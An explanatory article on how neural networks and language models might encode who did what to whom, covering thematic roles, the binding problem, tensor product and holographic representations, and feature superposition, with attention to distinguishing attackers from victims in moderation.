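# How neural networks represent who did what to whom, and what this means for recognising harm

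## Why the same words can describe opposite events

"The guard struck the nurse" and "the nurse struck the guard" contain the same words but describe opposite events. The nurse is hurt in the first and the guard in the second. A neural network is a program that turns its input into lists of numbers and learns from examples how to transform them. It can distinguish the two events only if those numbers encode who struck whom. Linguists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have studied for decades how a network could do this. The question has become more practical now that companies use language models, which are neural networks for text, to moderate online posts and to answer people who write about violence.

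### Agents, patients and grammatical subjects

Linguists call the participant who performs an action the agent and the participant who undergoes it the patient. In "the guard struck the nurse", the guard is the agent and the nurse is the patient. Agent and patient are roles in an event, and the person, thing or word that occupies a role is its filler. Swapping the fillers while keeping the action gives "the nurse struck the guard". Two sentences that differ in this way form a role-reversed pair. Events can have other roles too, such as the instrument, which is the torch in "the guard struck the nurse with a torch".

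Rissman and Majid (2019), in *Thematic roles*, a review of work in linguistics and psychology, assume that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines these roles. They point instead to the typical properties that the linguist David Dowty listed. An agent is typically sentient, acts on purpose and causes something to happen, while a patient is typically affected by the action and changes state. A guard who swings an arm without looking and hits the nurse is still the agent, even though the guard did not hit the nurse on purpose.

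People still pick out the two roles very quickly. In an experiment by Hafri, Papafragou and Trueswell that Rissman and Majid describe, adults saw scenes, such as a girl pushing a boy, for 37 or 73 milliseconds. Even at 37 milliseconds, they did better than chance on questions like "is the boy performing the action?". In a follow-up experiment, people only had to locate a person of a certain gender or shirt colour, but they were slower when that person's role differed from the role of the previous person they had looked for.

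The agent is easy to confuse with the grammatical subject, which is a position in the sentence, usually before the verb in English. In "the nurse was struck by the guard", the nurse is the subject, but the guard is the agent because the guard does the striking. *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with "the poet quoted the diplomat" and "the diplomat was quoted by the poet", which have different subjects but the same agent. A passive sentence can also leave out the agent, as in "the nurse was struck".

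The order of the nouns does not determine who acts. *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production* contrasts "the surfer sees the violinist" with "the surfer is seen by the violinist". The content words come in the same order in both, and only the form of the verb and the word "by" show that the roles are swapped. So a code that records which noun is the subject does not thereby record which noun is the agent. To do that, it has to combine the position of the noun with the form of the verb.

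Readers can often tell who did what to whom without relying on grammar. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, gives the example "the ball was kicked by the boy". Common sense is enough here, because balls do not kick boys. It doesn't help with "the chef was pushed by the painter", since either could push the other. Reversible sentences like this are a better test of whether a system understands grammar, because it can't do well just by guessing the more likely event. The guard and the nurse are reversible too, though perhaps not perfectly, since a reader may expect guards to hit people more often than nurses do.

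### How a language model holds a sentence

A vector is a list of numbers. It also marks a point or a direction in a space with one dimension per number, so two vectors can be near each other or far apart. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. A sentence therefore enters the network as a list of vectors.

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this vector as starting as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position in the text, though many newer models introduce position later. Each layer then reads the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back in. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 96 layers.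 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries everything one layer passes to another. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Only one part of the transformer moves information from word to word, and that is the attention head. Each attention layer contains several heads side by side. For the token at position i, a head gives a weight a(i, j) to every position j that it can see, takes some of the information in the residual stream there, x(j), and adds the weighted total to the stream at i:

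output(i) = O · Σ a(i, j) · V · x(j)

Training fixes the matrices V and O, which determine what information the head reads from one position and how it writes that information to another. The attention weights depend on the text, because the head computes them from the vectors at both positions. At "struck", for instance, a head could give most of its weight to "guard" and so bring information about the guard to the verb. The other main kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position independently of the others.

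In the models that most chatbots use, a head can attend only to its own position and earlier ones. When such a model reaches the word "guard" in "the guard struck the nurse", its vectors are therefore the same as they would be at that point in "the guard was struck by the nurse". The vector at "guard" cannot record whether the guard is agent or patient, because that depends on words that come later. If the model records the guard's role at all, it must do so at a later token.

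Researchers look for such records with two main tools. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers that an input produces inside it. Someone could collect activations for a thousand sentences about guards and nurses, label each with its agent, train a probe on half and test it on the other half. Success shows that the information is available, but both *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stress that this does not show that the network uses it. A probe may also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the target. If all thousand sentences were active, a probe for the agent could score perfectly by finding the subject, and it would then name the wrong person in every passive sentence.

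Neuroscientists do much the same with brain scans. Frankland and Greene (2015) found two neighbouring regions in the temporal lobe, one with information about who the agent was and the other about who the patient was. A classifier could also distinguish "the truck hit the ball" from "the ball hit the truck" using activity in this part of the brain. *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* (2021) reanalyses their data, and *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* tries to reproduce the classifier result in simulation.

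An intervention goes further than a probe, because the researcher changes the activations and checks whether the network's behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. A common form is activation patching, which *MURANO* (2026) defines as taking an activation from a run on one input, inserting it at the same place in a run on another, and measuring the effect on the output. Suppose a model has read "the guard struck the nurse" and must answer who was hurt. If a patch from "the nurse struck the guard" changes the answer from "the nurse" to "the guard", and a patch from an unrelated sentence does not, the model probably relies on role information carried by the patched activations.

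### The bag of concepts and the binding problem

The simplest way to get one vector for a whole sentence is to add up the vectors of its words. Suppose guard = [2, 1], struck = [0, 3] and nurse = [1, −1]. We can ignore "the" because it occurs twice in both sentences below. The sum for "the guard struck the nurse" is [3, 3]. The sum for "the nurse struck the guard" is also [3, 3], because word order doesn't affect the sum.

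| Sentence | Subject | Agent | Sum of word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard struck the nurse | guard | guard | [3, 3] |
| The nurse struck the guard | nurse | nurse | [3, 3] |
| The nurse was struck by the guard | nurse | guard | [4, 4] |
| The guard was struck by the nurse | guard | nurse | [4, 4] |

The code gives opposite events the same vector and gives different vectors to two descriptions of the same event. Such a representation is a bag of concepts, meaning that it records which concepts are present but not how they are related. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" to show that the linear representation hypothesis, a popular account of what goes on inside language models, has the same problem. In one version of this hypothesis, a vector inside a network is the sum of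 the vectors for the concepts it encodes.

Position vectors do not help if the model only adds them up. Every five-word sentence has the same five positions, so their vectors have the same sum whichever noun comes first. An attention head in the first layer that gave equal weight to every word would also produce a bag of concepts. A transformer can avoid this because it keeps a separate vector for each token and its heads can weight some positions more than others. It receives the order of the words, but only experiments can show whether its layers turn that order into a record of agent and patient.

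Adding more specific concepts to the bag, such as "guard-as-agent" and "nurse-as-patient", would separate the two sentences, but in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that this fails when there are two events to store. Suppose the guard struck the nurse and the visitor pushed the porter. The code now contains guard-as-agent, nurse-as-patient, visitor-as-agent, porter-as-patient, striking and pushing. It would contain the same items if the guard had pushed the porter and the visitor had struck the nurse. Still finer labels, such as "agent of a striking of the nurse", would remove this ambiguity but would require about as many labels as there are sentences. For a similar reason, McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that language models store a separate concept for every pairing of word and position. They favour a scheme that builds each pairing by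 multiplying a filler vector with a role vector.

Binding means recording which filler goes with which role, or which attribute with which entity. The binding problem is the question of how a network of simple units can do this, and it comes from research on the brain and on early artificial networks. *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, by von der Malsburg, retells an example that Frank Rosenblatt gave in 1961. A network has four units, which respond to a triangle anywhere, a square anywhere, any object in the upper half of the visual field and any object in the lower half. An output unit meant to detect a square in the upper half responds when "square" and "upper" are active together. A triangle above a square activates all four units, so the output unit responds even though the square is in the lower half. People make similar mistakes when they see a display too briefly.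 In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) traced several difficulties of brain theory to its lack of a way to express relations between active cells, and proposed that the fine timing of the cells' signals expresses them. Love's *Utilizing Time* gives an example close to that of the guard and the nurse. A network that represents "John hit Ted" by switching on units for John, hit and Ted has also represented "Ted hit John". In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) still saw the inability to bind flexibly as the main reason why the networks of their day generalised less well than people.

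### Why harm depends on roles

A bag of concepts is enough for a filter that only has to find texts about violence, because two people and the word "struck" already suggest that somebody may have been hurt. But it does not record who was hurt. If the nurse writes "the guard struck me", the message is a victim's report, whereas "I struck the guard" is an admission. The words are the same apart from "I" and "me", but the first message calls for helping and protecting the writer, and the second for asking what the writer did. A filter that treats them alike will either block victims along with attackers or let both through.

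A system can also get the roles right by guessing from who usually does what. If guards strike people more often than nurses do in the texts from which a model learned, guessing that the guard is the agent will usually work. The model will make its errors when a nurse attacks a guard, and generally when the victim does not fit the usual pattern. Average accuracy on everyday text could hide these errors almost completely, but testing with role-reversed pairs reveals them.

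Most research on binding uses sentences in which nobody is hurt, such as ones about poets quoting diplomats or doctors helping lawyers. A model that keeps the roles apart in these sentences may also do so when the verb is "struck", since the grammar is identical. But it may represent the roles without using them to judge whether a message is dangerous, because it relies on the alarming verb alone. Results on neutral sentences make it plausible that a model could tell attacker from victim, but tests on harmful sentences are needed to show whether it does.

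Even a perfect record of who did what to whom leaves open whether anyone did wrong. A nurse who gives a guard an injection is the agent of an act that pierces the guard's skin, but the guard has normally agreed to it. Two people who spar at a boxing club also consent to being hit. Intention matters too, since a guard who hits someone by swinging an arm without looking may have been careless or merely unlucky. Theories of blame disagree about how to weigh such facts, which the roles do not contain. If the guard had the nurse by the throat, "the nurse struck the guard" describes self-defence, but the same sentence, with the same agent and patient, can also describe an unprovoked attack.

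## How a vector can pair participants with roles

Adding up word vectors loses the difference between "the guard struck the nurse" and "the nurse struck the guard", and adding vectors for the roles does not bring it back. For example, if we leave out the verb and set guard = (2, 1), nurse = (1, 3), agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1), the participants add up to (3, 4) in both sentences. Adding the roles gives (4, 5) in both, because a sum does not show which of its terms belong together.

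Multiplication keeps that information. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) uses it to define the tensor product representation, a general way for a network to store what fills which role. The work began as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had argued that such networks could not represent structure adequately.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

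The first step is to choose the roles and write the sentence as a set of pairs, here the guard with agent and the nurse with patient. Each filler and each role has its own vector. To bind a pair, the code multiplies every entry of the filler vector by every entry of the role vector. This operation is the tensor product, with the symbol ⊗. For two vectors it gives a matrix with one row per filler entry and one column per role entry (the inner brackets below are rows):

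guard ⊗ agent = [[2 × 1, 2 × 0], [1 × 1, 1 × 0]] = [[2, 0], [1, 0]]

nurse ⊗ patient = [[1 × 0, 1 × 1], [3 × 0, 3 × 1]] = [[0, 1], [0, 3]]

The last step adds the matrices for all the pairs. If fᵢ is the filler of role rᵢ, the whole code is

code = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

For "the guard struck the nurse", this comes to [[2, 1], [1, 3]]. The reversed sentence pairs the nurse with agent and the guard with patient, which gives [[1, 2], [3, 1]], so the two events now have different codes.

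A later part of the network may need to get a participant back out, and the calculation that does this is unbinding. It uses the dot product of two vectors, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Each role needs an unbinding vector u whose dot product is 1 with its own role vector and 0 with every other role vector in the code. For the agent role here, u = (1, 0). Taking the dot product of each row of the matrix with u gives

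[[2, 1], [1, 3]] · (1, 0) = (2, 1) = guard

The same calculation on the reversed sentence gives (1, 3), the nurse. In the original sentence, it gives the guard because the guard's pair contributes the guard times 1 and the nurse's pair contributes the nurse times 0. Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact whenever each role has a single filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Linearly dependent role vectors cause errors, which the next section covers.

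Unbinding also works in the other direction, from a participant to a role. The vector (0.6, −0.2) has a dot product of 1 with the guard's vector and 0 with the nurse's. Its dot products with the columns of the matrix are (1, 0), the agent vector, so the guard is the agent. For the reversed sentence they are (0, 1), the patient vector. If the guard struck himself, they are (1, 1), the sum of both role vectors. This direction is often more useful for a message about violence, because the question is what one particular person did.

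With these simple role vectors, the first column of the matrix holds the agent and the second holds the patient, like two boxes with labels. The formula does not require such boxes. Take agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1) instead. "The guard struck the nurse" becomes [[3, 1], [4, −2]] and the reversed sentence becomes [[3, −1], [4, 2]]. The first column is now the bag of concepts, (3, 4), in both cases, and only the second column distinguishes the events. Unbinding with (0.5, 0.5) still recovers the guard exactly, although no single number belongs to the guard any more. A researcher who examined the numbers one at a time would not find the agent. McCoy and colleagues go a step further and allow a linear transformation of the whole matrix, which turns it into a vector of any length and may stretch and rotate it:

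representation = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

W is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. This version can describe networks whose activations look nothing like a table of roles.

The formula also does not specify what the roles are. If they are "first noun" and "second noun" and the code omits the form of the verb, a network can have a valid tensor product representation of a sentence without recording who the agent is.

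### Codes of fixed length

Tensor products take up a lot of space. If fillers and roles have 500 entries each, one pair needs a matrix of 250,000 numbers, and multiplying by a third vector of that size raises this to 125 million. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, avoided the growth by compressing each matrix back to the length of the original vectors. The operation is circular convolution, which adds up the entries of the matrix along its diagonals, with each diagonal continuing on the other side when it reaches an edge. For vectors c and x with two entries,

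c ⊛ x = (c₀x₀ + c₁x₁, c₀x₁ + c₁x₀)

In the running example, [[2, 1], [1, 3]] shrinks to (2 + 3, 1 + 1) = (5, 2), while the reversed sentence gives (2, 5). The vectors still distinguish the two orders, using two numbers instead of the tensor product's four.

The drawback is that unbinding becomes approximate. Applying Plate's unbinding rule to (5, 2) with the agent role returns (5, 2), which is the guard's vector plus an unwanted remainder from the nurse. The system therefore needs a clean-up memory, a store of all the vectors it might have to produce, from which it picks the closest. The dot product of (5, 2) is 12 with the guard and 11 with the nurse, so the system picks the guard by a narrow margin.

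Real systems use random vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, where the remainder behaves like noise and the margin is usually wider. Plate simulated the method with 512 entries. For the agent of "Mark ate the fish", the result scored 0.62 with Mark, 0.47 with John and 0.41 with Paul. The next-highest scores were also for people because Plate had built the vectors for people from shared features. If the method makes a mistake, it is likely to confuse similar participants.

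Plate's method belongs to a family called vector symbolic architectures. They all bind vectors with some operation and combine the results by addition, or something close to it. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) covers eleven versions, some with exact unbinding and some with approximate unbinding. The binding operation may multiply two vectors entry by entry, or shuffle the filler's entries in a way that depends on the role. *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing* (2025) describes vectors that typically have 1,000 entries or more. Most of these schemes keep the number of entries constant, mainly because, as *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) explains, the same operations can then be applied to their own results. For example, a vector for a whole event can be a filler in a larger event.

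### One concept for each pair

A network could also work without multiplication, by adding separately learned vectors for pairs such as "guard-as-agent". This is enough to represent a single event. The simplest form of this scheme has one unit per pair. Smolensky treats that form as a special case of the tensor product in which every filler and every role has a single active unit.

The first objection to this scheme is that it needs too many vectors. With 10,000 nouns and 20 roles, a network would need 200,000 vectors for pairs, whereas multiplication needs only 10,020 vectors for fillers and roles. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, call the number needed for natural language "hopelessly large". But a network could still use the scheme if it stored only the pairs that come up often in its training text.

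Generalisation is the more serious problem. If the vectors for pairs are arbitrary, the vector for "nurse-as-patient" contains no information about the vector for "nurse-as-agent". A network that had read only about nurses being hit would have learned nothing that helps it represent a nurse hitting somebody. With multiplication, the network can compute the vector for the new pair from the vectors for "nurse" and "agent", which it already has from other sentences.

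*Learning to perform role-filler binding with schematic knowledge* (2021) shows that small networks can bind people to roles without relying on stored pairs. The networks read short stories about an evening at a coffee shop, one word at a time, and then had to name the person in a certain role, such as the poet. In one version, every story gave its characters new random vectors, in both training and testing, so no network could have learned a concept like "Chris-as-poet" in advance. Two designs with an additional memory still learned the task when the training stories were varied enough. One of them, the Fast Weights network, also learned who usually filled a role and still answered correctly when a story broke the pattern. A system that reads about violence likewise has to use what is typical when the text is unclear and follow the grammar when the text is clear.

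Multiplying participant and role vectors does not guarantee that a network will handle new combinations of the two. Kim and Linzen found that networks trained on words such as "hedgehog" only as subjects often made errors when those words appeared as objects. McCoy and colleagues cite this result, and one explanation they offer is that training may produce orderly vectors only for the combinations in the training data. The network may then fail to compute the right vector for a new combination, even though the formula defines it.

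### Two events in one text

Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to labels such as "guard-as-agent" also applies to the simple tensor product code when a report describes more than one event, as most reports of violence do. For example, with doctor = (4, 0), adding the four participant-role pairs in "The guard struck the nurse and the nurse called the doctor" gives [[3, 5], [4, 3]]. Unbinding the agent returns (3, 4), the sum of the guard and nurse vectors. "The nurse struck the doctor and the guard called the nurse" has the same code, even though the nurse is now the attacker.

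Smolensky describes the same confusion for pairs of letters. The code has to record which role belongs to which event, and there are several ways to do this.

| Method | Code for the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Roles specific to a verb | guard ⊗ strike ⊗ agent + nurse ⊗ strike ⊗ patient + nurse ⊗ call ⊗ agent + doctor ⊗ call ⊗ patient | Mixes up two events with the same verb |
| One product per event | strike ⊗ guard ⊗ nurse + call ⊗ nurse ⊗ doctor | Has no natural place for missing or additional participants |
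| A label for each event | (strike ⊗ action + guard ⊗ agent + nurse ⊗ patient) ⊗ event 1 + (call ⊗ action + nurse ⊗ agent + doctor ⊗ patient) ⊗ event 2 | Needs a rule for giving out labels |

Roles can be specific to a verb, so that "the one who strikes" and "the one who calls" replace a general agent role. Smolensky finds such roles in an earlier model by McClelland and Kawamoto, which had "loves-agent" and "break-patient", among others. Plate also uses them but builds each one partly from a general role, so in his simulation the general agent role could still find Mark in "Mark ate the fish", with a score of 0.40 instead of 0.62. Verb-specific roles fail when the same verb describes two events at once. If the guard struck the nurse and the visitor struck the porter, the role "strike-agent" has two fillers and the code no longer shows who hit whom.

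Multiplying the action and both participants into one product solves that case, because each product holds one complete event. This works less well when a sentence names only the victim, as in "the nurse was struck", or also mentions a weapon. The encoding then needs a placeholder for the missing agent or another factor for the weapon, so events no longer all have the same form.

Event labels can handle any number of participants, however often verbs repeat. The label may come from the words' place in the sentence. For sentences with two clauses, McCoy and colleagues tried roles based on a word's position counted from both ends of the sentence, and roles based on the grammatical links from a word to the main verb. In "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", either kind gives the runner and the sailor different roles, even though both are agents.

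In Plate's fixed-length version, an event can fill a role in a larger event, so the vector for "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" contains the vector for "Mark ate the fish". Unbinding the eater in one step gave Mark a score of 0.27 and Paul 0.23, close enough to risk confusing them. Recovering the inner event first and cleaning it up brought Mark's score back to 0.62. But this worked because the clean-up memory already contained the whole inner event, and a system reading about a new assault would first have to store the assault in that memory.

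Another weakness of circular convolution here is that it gives the same result whichever order the vectors are multiplied in. Suppose A causing B led to C causing D. B is then the effect within the cause, and C is the cause within the effect. Both get the same combined role, so the code represents these two roles identically. Plate fixes this by rearranging the entries of the two vectors differently before convolving them, so that their order changes the result.

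A transformer can also store the events at different tokens, with the pairs for the guard and the nurse at one and the pairs for the call at another, so neither vector has to hold both events. The problem returns wherever the model represents a whole passage with one vector.

### What each code predicts

These codes make different predictions about a network's activations. A bag of concepts predicts identical vectors for role-reversed sentences. A tensor product code with perpendicular role vectors of equal length predicts that the similarity of the two sentence vectors depends on how similar the participants are. If the participants' vectors also have equal length, the cosine between the sentence vectors, which measures how closely their directions agree, equals the cosine between the participants' vectors. So swapping a doctor and a nurse should change the code less than swapping a doctor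 and a tiger. Plate's method gave a similarity score of 0.33 for "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John", and 0.71 for "John saw the fish" and "John saw Mark", which share an agent.

Another test replaces only one participant. Zhang and McCoy show that in a tensor product code, the resulting change to the vector does not depend on the rest of the sentence. In the running example, changing the patient from the doctor to the nurse adds [[0, −3], [0, 3]], whether the agent is the guard or the porter. Adding this difference to a network's activations should therefore make it behave as if it had read about the nurse instead of the doctor. With one product per event, the change would depend on who the agent is, so the test can distinguish that method from the others. It cannot distinguish multiplication from stored pairs, because swapping "doctor-as-patient" for "nurse-as-patient" also makes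 the same change every time.

To tell those two apart, McCoy and colleagues fit the formula to a network's activations while leaving out every sentence that contains certain pairs, such as a scientist as subject. They then use the formula to predict the activations for those pairs. If the network multiplies fillers and roles, the prediction should work. If it stores each pair separately, the known pairs contain no information about the missing ones, and one can only guess which leftover word goes in which leftover role. The chance of guessing all n missing pairs correctly is 1/n!, or one half for two pairs and one sixth for three. A later section reports how language models do on this test.

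Testing on new verbs shows whether a network has a general agent role or only roles such as "strike-agent". *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* ran this test on Frankland and Greene's brain scans of 25 people reading sentences about a man, a girl, a dog and a cat. The model learned from sentences with four verbs and then had to identify the agent or patient in sentences with a fifth. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the effects were only about one or two percentage points. The study also tested whether agents and patients occupy separate groups of brain cells, like the two columns of the first matrix. If they do, including the patient in the model should not help it find the agent in a region that holds only agents. The study concluded that the two patterns overlap, but the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

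A good fit cannot show whether a network uses Plate's method or the full tensor product because, as McCoy and colleagues note, all the major vector symbolic architectures are tensor product representations followed by a suitable linear transformation. In the earlier example, that transformation was adding along the diagonals, which turned [[2, 1], [1, 3]] into (5, 2). Telling the two methods apart would require other evidence, such as the kinds of errors that appear as more pairs are added to the same vector.

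## What happens when several pairs share one vector

A tensor product code adds the guard's pair and the nurse's pair together in one matrix. Storing several items in one vector by adding them is called superposition. Researchers who study the internals of language models often use the same word to mean that a network has more concept directions than dimensions, so the directions overlap. A clearer name for this second meaning is feature superposition.

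Feature superposition can occur without adding pairs, and vice versa. A network with a thousand concepts and a perpendicular direction for each has no feature superposition, but it still has to add two pairs to represent the guard and the nurse in one vector. If a network has five concepts in two dimensions, their directions overlap even when a text mentions only one of them. Both overlapping directions and added pairs can cause crosstalk, the error that other stored items add when a network reads one item from a shared vector.

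### Crosstalk between agent and patient

In the earlier example, the agent vector (1, 0) and the patient vector (0, 1) were perpendicular. Suppose the patient vector is (0.6, 0.8) instead. It still has length 1, but it now leans towards the agent vector. With guard = (2, 1) and nurse = (1, 3) as before, the code for "the guard struck the nurse" is

[[2, 0], [1, 0]] + [[0.6, 0.8], [1.8, 2.4]] = [[2.6, 0.8], [2.8, 2.4]]

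The most obvious way to find the agent is to take the dot product of each row with the agent vector. This gives (2.6, 2.8). The dot product of that result with the guard vector is 8, and with the nurse vector it is 11, so a system that picks the higher score names the nurse as the attacker.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, split such a readout into a signal and crosstalk. For a readout vector v, the split is

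readout = guard × (agent · v) + nurse × (patient · v)

With v = agent, this is the guard's vector times 1 plus the nurse's vector times 0.6, where 0.6 is the overlap between the two role vectors. That overlap is enough to change the answer from the guard to the nurse because the nurse's vector is longer. A system that compared only directions would still pick the guard, with a cosine of 0.94 against 0.91 for the nurse.

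The vector (1, −0.75) works better because its dot product is 1 with the agent vector and 0 with the patient vector. It returns (2.6 − 0.6, 2.8 − 1.8) = (2, 1), which is exactly the guard's vector. The code therefore already contained this information, and the error came from the readout.

A test that used only sentences about nurses attacking guards would miss this error. For "the nurse struck the guard", reading with the agent vector returns (2.2, 3.6), which scores 8 with the guard and 13 with the nurse, so the readout correctly gives the nurse as the agent. But it gives the nurse as the agent in both sentences, so it would identify the victim as the attacker in every report of a guard attacking a nurse.

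A probe can learn the better readout vector from examples because it doesn't have to use the agent vector. It may therefore find the right agent even when the model's later layers use a poor readout and give the wrong answer. A probe may also fail to find the agent when the model gets it right. Shi and colleagues point out that a low score for a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, does not show that the information is absent.

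Exact readouts are more sensitive to noise when the roles are very similar. If two role vectors of length 1 overlap by c, the shortest exact readout vector has length 1/√(1 − c²), and it can amplify any other noise in the code by up to that factor. The factor is 1.25 for an overlap of 0.6, but about 7 for an overlap of 0.99.

### When no exact readout exists

An exact readout for every role requires linearly independent role vectors. Suppose the guard struck the nurse with a torch, and the instrument role has the vector (0, 1). The patient vector is then a weighted sum of the other two, 0.6 × agent + 0.8 × instrument. To recover only the agent, a readout vector must have a dot product of 1 with the agent vector and 0 with the other two. Only (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the agent and 0 for the patient, but it gives −0.75 for the instrument, so it returns the guard minus three quarters of the torch.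 Reading with (1, 0) excludes the torch but returns the guard plus 0.6 times the nurse. Exact readouts for three roles need vectors with at least three entries.

A system may still be able to recover the participants by other means. If it knows which people and things could be involved, it can compute the code for each possible combination and look for the one that matches. This fails only if two combinations have the same code. In the worst case, the agent and patient roles have identical vectors, so "the guard struck the nurse" and "the nurse struck the guard" have the same code, as in a bag of concepts, and no calculation can distinguish them.

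### How many pairs fit

A rough estimate of capacity suggests that overfull vectors are not why networks confuse agents and patients, at least in short sentences. The estimate relies on the fact that random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular, which *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) describes as the basis of vector symbolic architectures.

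Suppose each bound pair is a random vector of length 1 with n entries. The dot product of two such vectors is 0 on average and typically about 1/√n in size. To check whether a sum of k pairs contains a certain pair, a system takes the dot product of the sum with that pair's vector. The pair itself contributes 1. The other k − 1 pairs contribute small positive and negative amounts that partly cancel, so the typical noise is

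noise ≈ √((k − 1)/n)

For 10 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, this is √(9/4096), or about 0.05, compared with a signal of 1. For two pairs, it is less than 0.02.

A large vocabulary makes little difference. If the system compared the sum of 10 pairs with 10,000 pairs that are not in it, the highest score would typically be about 0.2. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* cites Plate's result that the number of candidate vectors can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions without loss of accuracy.

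Simulations are consistent with this. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) added up random vectors and tested whether those in the sum could still be told apart from others. Its conservative limits were 25 vectors for 256 dimensions, 50 for 512 and 100 for 1,024. The formula gives a noise of about 0.31 at all three. At the same rate of about one vector for every ten dimensions, 4,096 dimensions would hold about 400 vectors.

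These figures describe typical cases, and guarantees for every possible case require more dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, if a single linear map must accurately read every combination of k active concepts, the number of dimensions it needs grows almost as fast as k². For a method that searches for a small set of concepts to explain the whole vector, the number grows roughly in proportion to k. Two participants and a verb are very few items for either method.

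Lack of room is therefore a poor explanation for errors on a sentence with two participants. The residual stream also carries other information, such as the topic and the next word, but even 400 other items of equal strength would add noise of only about 0.31 if their directions were random.

The weakest part of this estimate is its assumption that the vectors point in random directions. Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, found that the word vectors of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, are nearly perpendicular overall, but that related tokens point in similar directions. Two participants such as a doctor and a nurse may be harder to distinguish than the formula implies. Extra dimensions reduce accidental overlap, but they do not remove overlap learned in training. If the agent and patient vectors overlap by 0.6, the crosstalk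 is as large in 4,096 dimensions as in two. When a model confuses the two people in a short sentence, similar vectors or a poor readout are more likely causes than too many pairs sharing one vector.

Knittel and colleagues also found that the matrices in GPT-2's attention layers are nearly orthogonal, so they mostly rotate vectors and roughly preserve the distances between them. A network can use such a matrix M for binding, because M·guard + nurse is generally different from guard + M·nurse. This shows that GPT-2 has suitable parts for binding, but not that it uses them to record agents.

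### More concepts than dimensions

The modern discussion of feature superposition began with Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of features, f, into a shorter vector and then reconstruct it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog". The matrix W holds one direction for each feature, b is a fixed vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The networks gave the most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest when most features were present most of the time. When features were rare, the networks kept more features than they had dimensions and arranged the directions in opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons.

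A small example in Shi and colleagues shows why sharing helps. Two features share a single number h. The first adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1, so the sign of h shows which one is present. The code fails only if both are present, because h is then 0 and both seem absent. If each feature independently occurs in one text in a hundred, both occur together in one text in ten thousand. The average squared error, summed over both features, is then 0.0002, compared with 0.01 if the network stores one feature perfectly and always treats the other as absent.

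Saving space in this way could disturb binding. For example, a network whose training texts rarely had both a guard and a nurse attacking might store "guard-as-agent" and "nurse-as-agent" as positive and negative values of the same number. This works well when only one of them attacks. But if the guard strikes the nurse and the nurse strikes back, the two features cancel, and the number is the same as if neither had attacked anyone. The toy models contained no agents or patients, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that feature superposition would disturb binding most in unusual cases.

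Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for a direct link between feature superposition and binding errors. They showed 500 pictures of coloured shapes to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and measured how strongly its neurons favoured each of 16 shapes, colours and positions. Pairs of features with higher superposition scores tended to be closer together in CLIP's output and easier to confuse, though the researchers call the correlation weak.

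The way they measured superposition and errors weakens the evidence further. Their superposition score adds up the neurons' preferences for each of the two features, so a pair can score highly even if no neuron responds to both. Their error rate counts how often a picture's vector is closest to the average for the wrong feature. This measures mistakes about which features are present, not binding errors, which attach the right colour to the wrong shape.

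### Neurons with more than one meaning

Neurons that respond to unrelated things do not prove that feature directions overlap, though much of the case for feature superposition came from them. A neuron here is a single unit in a multi-layer perceptron, and its activation is one number. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular features that each have their own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

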